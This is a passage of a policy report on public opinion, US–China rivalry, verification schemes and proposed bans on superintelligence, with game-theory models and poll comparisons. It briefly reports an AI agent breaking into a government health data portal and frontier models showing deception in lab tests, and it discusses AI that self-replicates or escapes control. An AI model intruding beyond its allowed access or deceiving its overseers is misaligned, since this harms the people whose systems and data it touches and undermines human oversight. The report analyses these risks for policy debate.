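| AI's capability to cause them, third experiment (1–5) | +0.12 | No |
| How serious they would be, second experiment (1–10) | −0.42 | Just short of the threshold |
| How serious they would be, third experiment (1–10) | +0.11 | No |
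| How likely they are, second experiment (1–10) | +0.36 | No |
| How likely they are, third experiment (1–10) | +0.07 | No |

Only the second experiment showed any sign of distraction, and the larger third experiment did not replicate it. The third experiment's statistically unclear result doesn't rule out an effect, but a rough estimate from the published P value gives a 95% range for seriousness from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4 on the ten-point scale. Any distraction from reading a few headlines was therefore probably very small.

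Strangely, participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as the impact of present harms, even though extinction would be far worse than biased software. Perhaps they imagined something milder than extinction, or didn't think the scale could show the difference. This is another reason to be careful about treating answers about "extinction" as literal beliefs.

The experiments also have limits. Hoes and Gilardi recruited volunteers from one online panel, balanced for ideology and sex, in early 2024. They measured opinions right after participants read the headlines and did not survey them again later. Because the control group read nothing, the effects may come partly from simply reading about AI.

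Critics who say that warnings about extinction distract from other AI harms often mean that they distract institutions, which a survey of individuals can't test. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the experiments are evidence against the simple claim that the warnings distract individuals, but leaves open whether they divert funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A legislature has time for a limited number of hearings, so hearings on extinction could displace hearings on other harms even if voters worry about both. Researchers could test this by comparing the AI bills that committees considered before and after a surge in warnings about extinction.

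### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

Greg Kestin, a physicist, and Nate Soares surveyed people at a talk Soares gave at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience then asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people who took the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

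The median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. The jump was that large because people chose from seven wide ranges, and the median only had to move from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of the 89) didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

Newcomers changed their estimates most. Among 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate, none lowered it, and the average rose by 12 points. The average rose by 3 points among those who said they had read a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. This fits the idea that experts had already considered the arguments, but two people are far too few to show that the talk reassured experts. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity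 only after the event, when newcomers might have realised how little they had known.

Before the talk, 93% of people already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterward, 96% did, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. People also became more confident in their estimates, and newcomers again changed the most.

The study had no control group, so the researchers can't separate the argument's effect from the effects of answering the same question twice or of sitting in a room where most people seemed worried. Some participants may also have felt that they ought to report a higher number after listening for an hour to a speaker who was one of the two researchers.

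Missing answers could have exaggerated the change as well. About 180 people attended, and 40 took only the first survey. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average rise would have been

$$\frac{89 \times 6.4}{129} \approx 4.4 \text{ points}$$

instead of 6.4. The study gives a reasonable indication that a long discussion can move interested newcomers on the same evening. It can't show what the talk would have done to people who would never have attended, or what anyone in the audience believed a month later.

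### Messages, messengers and lasting opinion

The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi compared different messages, but all participants read headlines in the same newspaper's style. To test whether the messenger matters, a study would need to attribute identical words to different speakers.

Interviewers for Slingshot Strategies quoted Elon Musk's claim that AI is more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then asked whether people trusted him to manage the risk. Slingshot reports that many respondents agreed with the warning, but a majority didn't trust Musk. Because every respondent heard the warning attributed to Musk, the study can't show whether his name made it more or less persuasive.

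Comparing audiences shows why the choice of audience matters, though it can't answer the question about messengers either. In a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 70% of American voters agreed with the wording of the 2023 extinction statement. So did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024 and 93% of the people who came to hear Soares, who were asked before he began speaking. A campaign that tested its message only on people who attend its events would learn very little about everyone else.

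A good messenger experiment would randomly attribute the same warning to an AI executive, an independent scientist or a religious leader, while a comparison group read something unrelated. Within each messenger group, a random half would read about present harms instead of extinction. If the scientist and the executive had the same effect, campaigners could worry less about whom to quote. If only the religious leader persuaded religious conservatives, FLI would have better evidence for its decision to build a broad coalition.

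To show that framing changes lasting opinion, the researchers would have to return to the same people weeks and months later, after they had encountered opposing arguments. They should also ask about priorities before mentioning AI, so that a rise in salience would show up by itself. Such studies need to be large. With opinion near an even split, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ is roughly

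$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{d^2}.$$

Detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,570 people per group. If only 60% of them answered the later survey, a study would have to start with about 2,600 per group. If the effect faded to two points, it would need about 9,800 people per group at the end, nearly as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited for all three of their experiments combined.

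Real campaigns also work by repetition, which a single set of headlines can't imitate. FLI's $8 million advertising campaign could have been a good test if FLI had shown the advertisements in randomly chosen cities first. Pollsters could have asked residents of all the cities to name the country's most important problems before the campaign and several months after it ended.

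## Whether rivalry between countries rules out stopping

Many Americans who worry about superintelligence still oppose a halt, because China might not join it. They argue that if American companies stopped, Chinese companies would build superintelligence anyway, perhaps a few years later. The world would still risk losing control of it, and Americans would have less say in how safely it was built. If people did keep control, the Chinese government would gain the military and economic power that the United States had turned down.

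President Trump told reporters on 20 November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the same day that the United States "must stay ahead", according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*. The administration now uses SI, short for "super intelligence", to mean AI of every kind, so neither man was necessarily talking about machines that outperform everyone.

The argument is strongest against a permanent ban by one country, because any lead runs out eventually. It is weaker against a short pause, since a country with a year's lead can stop for most of that year and still be ahead. Bessent himself thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own supply of AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An American pause might slow Chinese developers too, because they would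 have fewer new American models to learn from.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A government that believes it can catch up has a good reason to speed up when its rival pauses.

Some people go further and say that superintelligence is inevitable. They would have to show that the leading countries couldn't stop together, because the race argument shows at most that one country can't prevent it alone. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and there is still no credible evidence that anyone has cloned a person. But human cloning offered no military advantage, so it is a poor guide to whether countries would hold back from a technology that offers one.

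### A game with two countries

Suppose two countries each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to build superintelligence. Winning alone is worth 10, losing is worth −10, and a tie or a joint halt is worth 0. If either country builds it, a catastrophe worth −100 to both occurs with probability $p$. A country that builds alone can expect $10(1-p) - 100p$, or $10 - 110p$. The table gives the first country's expected result in each case.

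| | The other country stops | The other country builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | $0$ | $-10-90p$ |
| **Build** | $10-110p$ | $-100p$ |

If the other country stops, building alone beats a joint halt only when

$$10-110p>0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p<\tfrac{1}{11}\approx 9\%.$$

If one country builds superintelligence, its rival is better off building it too, unless catastrophe is certain. The danger exists either way, and a country that builds at least avoids losing.

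Below 9%, this is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described between companies, so both countries build. Above 9%, each country prefers to stop if it trusts the other to stop. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both countries stopping is a stable outcome, but so is both countries building, and which one they reach depends on how much trust there is. If $q$ is the chance that the other country stops, stopping is the better choice when

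$$q \ge \frac{1-p}{10p}.$$

At a 10% risk of catastrophe, a country would need to be 90% sure that its rival would also stop before stopping itself. At a 20% risk it would need to be 40% sure, and at a 50% risk, only 10% sure. So someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate of a little over 10% could still refuse to stop without a very reliable agreement.

These payoffs are invented, and some of the results depend heavily on them. If losing were worth −50, because the winner could dominate the loser permanently, the trust needed at a 20% risk would rise from 40% to 77%. The 9% threshold would stay the same, because it depends only on the value of winning and the cost of catastrophe. The game also leaves out benefits such as cures and cheap energy. If a successful superintelligence brought every country benefits worth 5, building alone would have a higher expected payoff than a joint halt at risks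 up to about 13%.

The most important omission is probably haste. Two countries that are racing may skip tests that a lone builder would have time for. If racing raises the risk from $p$ to $r$, a country does better to stay out, even though its rival is building, when

$$r > 0.1 + 0.9p.$$

With $p$ at 10%, that means any $r$ above 19%. If racing doubled the risk to 20%, each country should stop regardless of what the other did, and the race argument would fail even on its own assumptions. This assumes that the remaining country would slow down once it had no competitor, which is far from certain.

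The two governments may also disagree about $p$, and verification can't resolve that disagreement. A president who calls fears of extinction a hoax, as Trump did in September, presumably puts $p$ near zero, so building looks better to him even if he trusts China completely.

### Does talk of a race help to create one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who study the long-term effects of AI at Cambridge, argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race could do harm even if nobody was seriously racing. It could encourage developers to neglect safety and make governments less willing to cooperate. They thought a real race would add to those dangers, and that if one country won, power would become concentrated.

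The game suggests how this could happen. When the risk is above 9%, Chinese leaders who hear an American speech about the need to beat China conclude that the United States won't stop, which makes it sensible for them to build. Their response then seems to confirm the need for a race. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a precedent. American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs later showed that it had very few, but by then the United States was already building many more of its own.

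Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that the evidence of a Chinese national race to superintelligence was weak and that Americans who claimed there was one could bring it about.

People who think the competition is real can accept that words matter but reply that the rivalry doesn't depend on them. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and China is trying to replace them. Bessent also says that hackers have used Chinese models in cyberattacks and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. This supports having better defensive tools than an attacker, but such tools don't obviously require superintelligence. A stronger argument against Ó hÉigeartaigh is that a Chinese company could reach superintelligence without a national plan to do so.

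### What Chinese leaders, companies and researchers have said

China's leaders talk about AI mainly as something to use throughout the economy and keep under control. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for the use of AI devices and agents by people and businesses, rising to more than 90% by 2030, but set no date for AGI. When President Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

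Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's goal is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Americans who cite these companies are right that somebody in China wants to build superintelligence, but as Ó hÉigeartaigh points out, this is different from a government programme. The difference would matter less if the government backed one of these companies.

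Chinese scientists have supported some firm limits. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University joined Yoshua Bengio and other researchers in calling for red lines, including one against AI that copies or improves itself without explicit human approval. But several senior figures rejected the slowdown that Amodei and Altman proposed, according to 谢 (2026) in *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*. They spoke in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, at a forum organised by universities in Hong Kong, Beijing and Singapore.

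Gao Wen, who directs a national laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a committee that advises the government on AI, said that "development is paramount." He would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gong Ke, who heads a state-backed institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces, not powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace of development. He pointed to civil aviation, which combines strict safety rules with steady innovation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chaired their session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it.

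The "Chinese leaders" in the headline are scientists and advisers, so their remarks aren't government policy. Their position is still closer to that of worried Americans than the headline suggests. Gao's exception for systems that rewrite their own goals could cover much of what people mean by recursive self-improvement, and Xue's warning is a reason to set the limits early. Gong's suspicion of vested interests is understandable, since Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips from China while asking it to slow down.

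### Checking on a rival

In the assurance game, a country needs much less trust in its rival if it can check whether the rival has stopped. Without checks, a rival can cheat. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ weapons programme after signing the treaty in 1972.

AI is easier to monitor than germs in one respect, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. The data centres that hold these chips use so much power that they are hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory, check where they go, and visit the data centres.

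Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it is training. Developers would keep a full record of every large training run. Inspectors would collect snapshots from a random sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to check that the record was accurate.

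The sample could be quite small. Suppose that a government declares all its chips but secretly uses 1% of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors examine 300 chips at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the guilty ones is

$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 95\%.$$

Checking the chips that a government declares misses undeclared chips and research that needs few chips, such as finding a better training method. Inspectors would also want access to each country's most valuable secrets, and both governments would suspect them of spying.

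American export controls may be making a stop harder to verify. Bessent reports that China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence, while it builds up its own industry. Trump recognised that withholding chips encourages China to make its own when he said, "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The controls probably slow Chinese AI today, but foreign inspectors would need Beijing's permission to count chips made in Chinese factories.

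The treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose would rely on this kind of monitoring. The United States and China would lead a coalition that would cap the size of training runs, restrict some research and keep all but small groups of advanced chips in monitored facilities. This treaty, or the international agreements that the Sanders–Casar bill calls for, could start with the two leading countries but would soon have to cover others, because a company that couldn't train a model at home might move abroad.

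### Threatening to sabotage a rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a method that needs less trust. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang later joined Meta. They think a country close to building superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, either by dominating them or by losing control of the superintelligence, so rivals would try to stop the project. They could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks against data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres.

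They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If each country knows that its rivals would wreck any attempt it made to build superintelligence, it has little reason to try. They argue that the major powers are already roughly in this position. They also argue that governments should make it more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centres far from cities.

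The proposal has a real advantage in the game, because it can work even when leaders don't fear catastrophe. Suppose that they put the risk at 5%, so that building alone is worth 4.5. If the rival succeeds in wrecking the project with probability $s$, at a cost of 5 to the builder, building is worth

$$4.5(1-s)-5s,$$

which is negative once $s$ is above about 47%. A rival with even odds of success could therefore deter the project.

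But nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can tell when somebody has used a nuclear weapon. AI development has no equally clear signal. A company could approach superintelligence through a series of ordinary model releases, and rival governments would have to decide which one justified an attack. They could wait until it was too late, or attack a foreign company over a model that wasn't dangerous. Sabotage also destroys hardware more easily than knowledge, so a determined government could start again in a better-protected place.

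The country under attack might also retaliate, which could start a war between nuclear powers. The loss of 5 that the game assigns to a wrecked project would then be far too low. Inspections would reduce this danger, because governments that could see each other's projects would be less likely to attack by mistake. Deterrence might work better as a way to enforce a treaty than as a replacement for one.

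### The dialogue with two names

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to begin new talks on AI safety. Former American officials argue in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that Washington would also learn about China's advances and weaknesses from such talks. The two sides met in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington, and had "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls this their first AI dialogue, although officials from both countries had discussed AI in Geneva in 2024.

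After the summit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are otherwise nearly identical. According to both, the two countries will discuss risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence". The different names could mislead people, because neither announcement mentions limits on superintelligence in the usual sense.

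A channel for the United States and China to tell each other about AI incidents could still be useful. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal. If an AI agent from the United States or China broke into the other country's systems, it could look like a deliberate attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Gong Ke also wants the two sides to agree on how to define AI accidents.

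On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that the countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

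Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that week. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in AI's military decisions and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions on its own. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The idea extends a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

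Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but didn't describe them. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said. He had previously insisted that regulation would help China win the AI race, so this was a notable change, though he still wanted the United States to win.

By early December the dialogue's status was unclear. The Free Press Journal, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on it in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but not to slow anything down. McGuire thought even the September results might be close to the most the relationship could bear.

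### Putting safety first and still wanting to win

Two polls from September 2026 seem to conflict on how much Americans care about the AI race. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world, according to The Straits Times. But CBS News found that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China.

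Reuters/Ipsos made people choose between two goals, while the CBS result is about only one of them. A person could support that goal in the CBS poll and still choose the other in the Reuters/Ipsos poll.

Many Americans hold both views, according to a 2025 survey that Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, and that 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% (80% + 79% − 100%) must have said both.

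| Poll | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Is safe development or staying ahead more important? | 73% safe development, 23% staying ahead |
| CBS/YouGov, September 2026 | Must the US develop AI faster than China? | Most say yes |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China? | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
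| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible? | 80% keep rules, 9% as fast as possible |
| Pew, June 2026 | How important is it for the US to lead the world in AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |

Many Americans want their country to lead in AI, but the Pew Research Center (2026) found that fewer than half consider this very or extremely important. In the same survey, 36% said China was more advanced in AI and 12% said the United States was, although Trump and Bessent both say the United States is ahead. If people who think their country is behind still put safety first, fear of China is less of an obstacle to restraint than politicians often assume.

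Voters still favour caution when a poll warns them about China. In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, 67% of voters supported restricting how powerful AI models could become, even at the risk of American companies falling behind China, and 14% disagreed, according to Vox. The institute favours regulation, but the Fox News poll that Balara reports also mentioned China and found a similar preference for caution.

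But none of these questions described China alone having superintelligence, which is a worse prospect than falling behind. They also didn't offer a halt that China would join, the outcome both sides prefer in the game once the risk passes 9%. A pollster could ask half of a sample about an American halt and the other half about a halt in both countries, checked by inspectors, to test whether a joint halt has the same appeal for AI that Forsberg saw in the nuclear freeze.

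## What governments have said and done

By December 2026, no government had committed to stopping the development of superintelligence, either alone or with a rival. Officials had been discussing the danger for three years, but how they talked about it had changed much more than their laws.

### From "catastrophic harm" to "super intelligence"

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second phrase mildly describes the fear that a machine could pursue goals nobody gave it. The signatories didn't mention extinction or superintelligence, and they promised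 little more than to study the risks together and meet again.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves, but no government took on the job of checking whether they kept that promise.

By the Paris summit of February 2025, the emphasis had shifted away from safety. About 60 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, in which "safe" was one adjective in a list. The statement emphasized access, jobs and energy use, and left out the Bletchley text's reference to catastrophic harm. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons. Vance objected to heavy regulation, while the British government complained that the statement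 did not adequately address national security.

Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The new name suggests a focus on hostile actors, though a system built by a well-meaning company could also escape human control. But the institute continued its research on loss of control and later funded outside work on alignment.

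The American changes went further. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. That June, the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July, the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". The plan acknowledges that nobody fully understands how frontier models work and proposes research on controlling them, on the grounds that the armed forces can't rely on a system they can't predict. It treats unpredictability more as an obstacle to using AI than as a reason to build it slowly.

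In a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Trump said that all US government documents would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he added. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) concludes from his remarks that he didn't know the word already had a specific meaning. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he also repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI in the speech.

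The new name makes AI sound impressive, but if every chatbot is "super intelligence," officials have no ordinary word left to distinguish a machine that far outperforms everyone, and the whole dispute depends on that distinction. The name also helps opponents of a ban, whether or not Trump intended it to, because a voter who uses the term as he does could easily think that a bill to ban superintelligence would ban ChatGPT.

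### The White House Accord

A week after the speech, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the executives were Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Forbes' *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs* (2026) describes terms covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The reported terms do not limit how capable a model may become.

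Trump called the Accord "morally binding" in NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), and has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". The Accord has no legal force. A signatory could perhaps be sued for breaking it, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and a false public promise about safety might count as deception. But deception is difficult to show when the promise is vague.

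The outside auditor is the most useful part, though an audit's value depends on the standard it applies. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with detailed rules that the company didn't write. No equivalent rules exist for deciding whether a model is safe, so an AI auditor might confirm only that a company followed its own procedures.

Biden had obtained similar voluntary promises from seven companies in July 2023, including outside testing before release. Three of those companies, Microsoft, Amazon and the start-up Inflection, did not sign the Accord. Microsoft's absence matters most because Suleyman's team there is openly working on a form of superintelligence.

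Even this was a change of direction for Trump. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) mentions two earlier steps: an executive order in June that created a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release, and plans to form an "AI Force" and appoint an AI czar. Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026) reports that Trump named Jay Clayton as czar on 4 October. There was still no federal law on superintelligence for Clayton to enforce.

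### What the ban bill would do

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Sanders and Casar say they want to hold AI companies to their own words. Sanders's Senate office quotes promises by Meta to "stop development", OpenAI to "halt further development" and Anthropic to "pause the scaling" of its models if safeguards fell behind, and claims that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to honour them. That claim was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had announced a two-week halt to some of its training in August.

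The bill has a permanent part and a temporary part. The permanent part would forbid anyone to develop, deploy, acquire or distribute superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). The bill defines a system as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026).

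The temporary part is a pause on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with $10^{25}$ or more operations. An operation here is one addition or multiplication, and training consists of enormous numbers of them. If one modern AI chip does about $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips reach the threshold in

$$\frac{10^{25}}{10{,}000 \times 4\times10^{14}} = 2.5 \text{ million seconds} \approx 29 \text{ days.}$$

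Renting those chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $14 million, which many start-ups could afford. So the pause would affect many more companies than the handful trying to build superintelligence. The pause is still far looser than the limit Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, because someone with only eight such chips would need 99 years to reach the same total.

The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, Stan reports, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. A board of scientists would advise the department, which could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

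The sponsors describe the pause as a way to get good rules, but nobody can say how long it would last, because that would depend on whether its supporters or its opponents were more willing to obstruct the other side. Federal departments are rarely fully staffed, and a new one would need a Senate-confirmed secretary and a budget approved by Congress. A president who disliked the pause would have a reason to fill the posts quickly and write lenient rules. Members of Congress who liked it could prolong it by withholding money.

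The harshest penalty for a company is what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forcing the company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. Companies could also forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation. People who recklessly broke the law, including company decision-makers, could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

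The definition matters much more when the penalty is prison. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and "most domains" is vague. Requiring recklessness would protect a researcher who made an honest mistake, but she still wouldn't know exactly what was illegal. The threshold of $10^{25}$ operations is cruder, but a company can work out in advance whether it will exceed that number.

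The new department would work with the State Department to seek international agreements banning superintelligence worldwide, and the sponsors would also use export controls to pursue that goal. The American ban would apply even without those agreements. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement.

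### Would it cover models that already exist?

The definition became narrower in the three weeks before the sponsors introduced the bill. In the summary of 3 September, Sanders and Casar counted any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Their release of 23 September, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* (2026), refers to AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", which excludes systems that only match it.

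The first version could well have covered products already on sale. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of that summary, and Greg Brockman said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI. AGI usually means AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, so the first version would have banned AGI as superintelligence.

The second version is closer to the usual meaning, but neither the summary nor the release specifies which humans the system is compared with. If a model beat a typical adult in 60 of 100 cognitive domains and the best specialist in 15, it would exceed human performance in most domains by the first standard but fall far short by the second. FLI avoids this problem by requiring a system to outperform all humans. Unless the bill also defines the comparison, a court might have to, and its choice would matter more than the change from "match" to "exceed".

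The bill's other provisions are more likely to affect existing models. Roll Call reports that it would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Anthropic's controlled tests had already produced deceptive behaviour in frontier models. Casar says the bill would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Companies already use AI to help build its successors, so the effect would depend largely on what "instead of humans" means. The sponsors also want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company could keep a model if it could remove them.

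The computing threshold would cover even older models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used about $2\times10^{25}$ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Tom's Guide is probably right that the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, and Casar said that it wouldn't pause all AI. But users could have to wait until the pause ended to get the next version of a chatbot, and the company behind the current version would eventually need a federal charter.

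### Who supports it and who doesn't

Some employees of the companies the bill would restrain have endorsed it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and that people "shouldn't be playing such games" with it. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thinks the current path will most probably end in an existential catastrophe. Both are risking their jobs by supporting the bill, so their sincerity is easy to believe. But the supporters are a few among many thousands of employees, and over a thousand of their colleagues had asked only for the option to slow down.

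The opponents include Trump and the ITIF's Daniel Castro, who thinks a ban would give China an advantage. Even Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the pro-regulation Alliance for Secure AI, didn't endorse the ban. He credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier, he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi. The sponsors are a long way from a majority if they can't win over an ally like him.

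Casar answers that no other industry sets its own rules based on its own tolerance for risk, and he has complained that AI is less regulated than the average food truck. This is a good argument for regulation, but it isn't by itself a reason to prefer a ban to the kind of licences and inspections that food trucks get.

The bill also conflicts with principles the US government had just persuaded other countries to accept. On 1 and 2 September, all members of the G20 group of large economies endorsed the Carolina Principles, which, according to Forkast, advise governments not to create new regulators specifically for AI. Sanders and Casar announced their plan for a new department the next day.

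### Rival bills, and laws already in force

Most other American proposals would make companies test and report. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. Its threshold is $10^{26}$ operations, ten times that of the Sanders–Casar bill. Developers above it would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying a system. According to Congress Docket, the programme would include classified tests, deliberate attempts to break the safeguards, outside assessment where feasible and plans for containment, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

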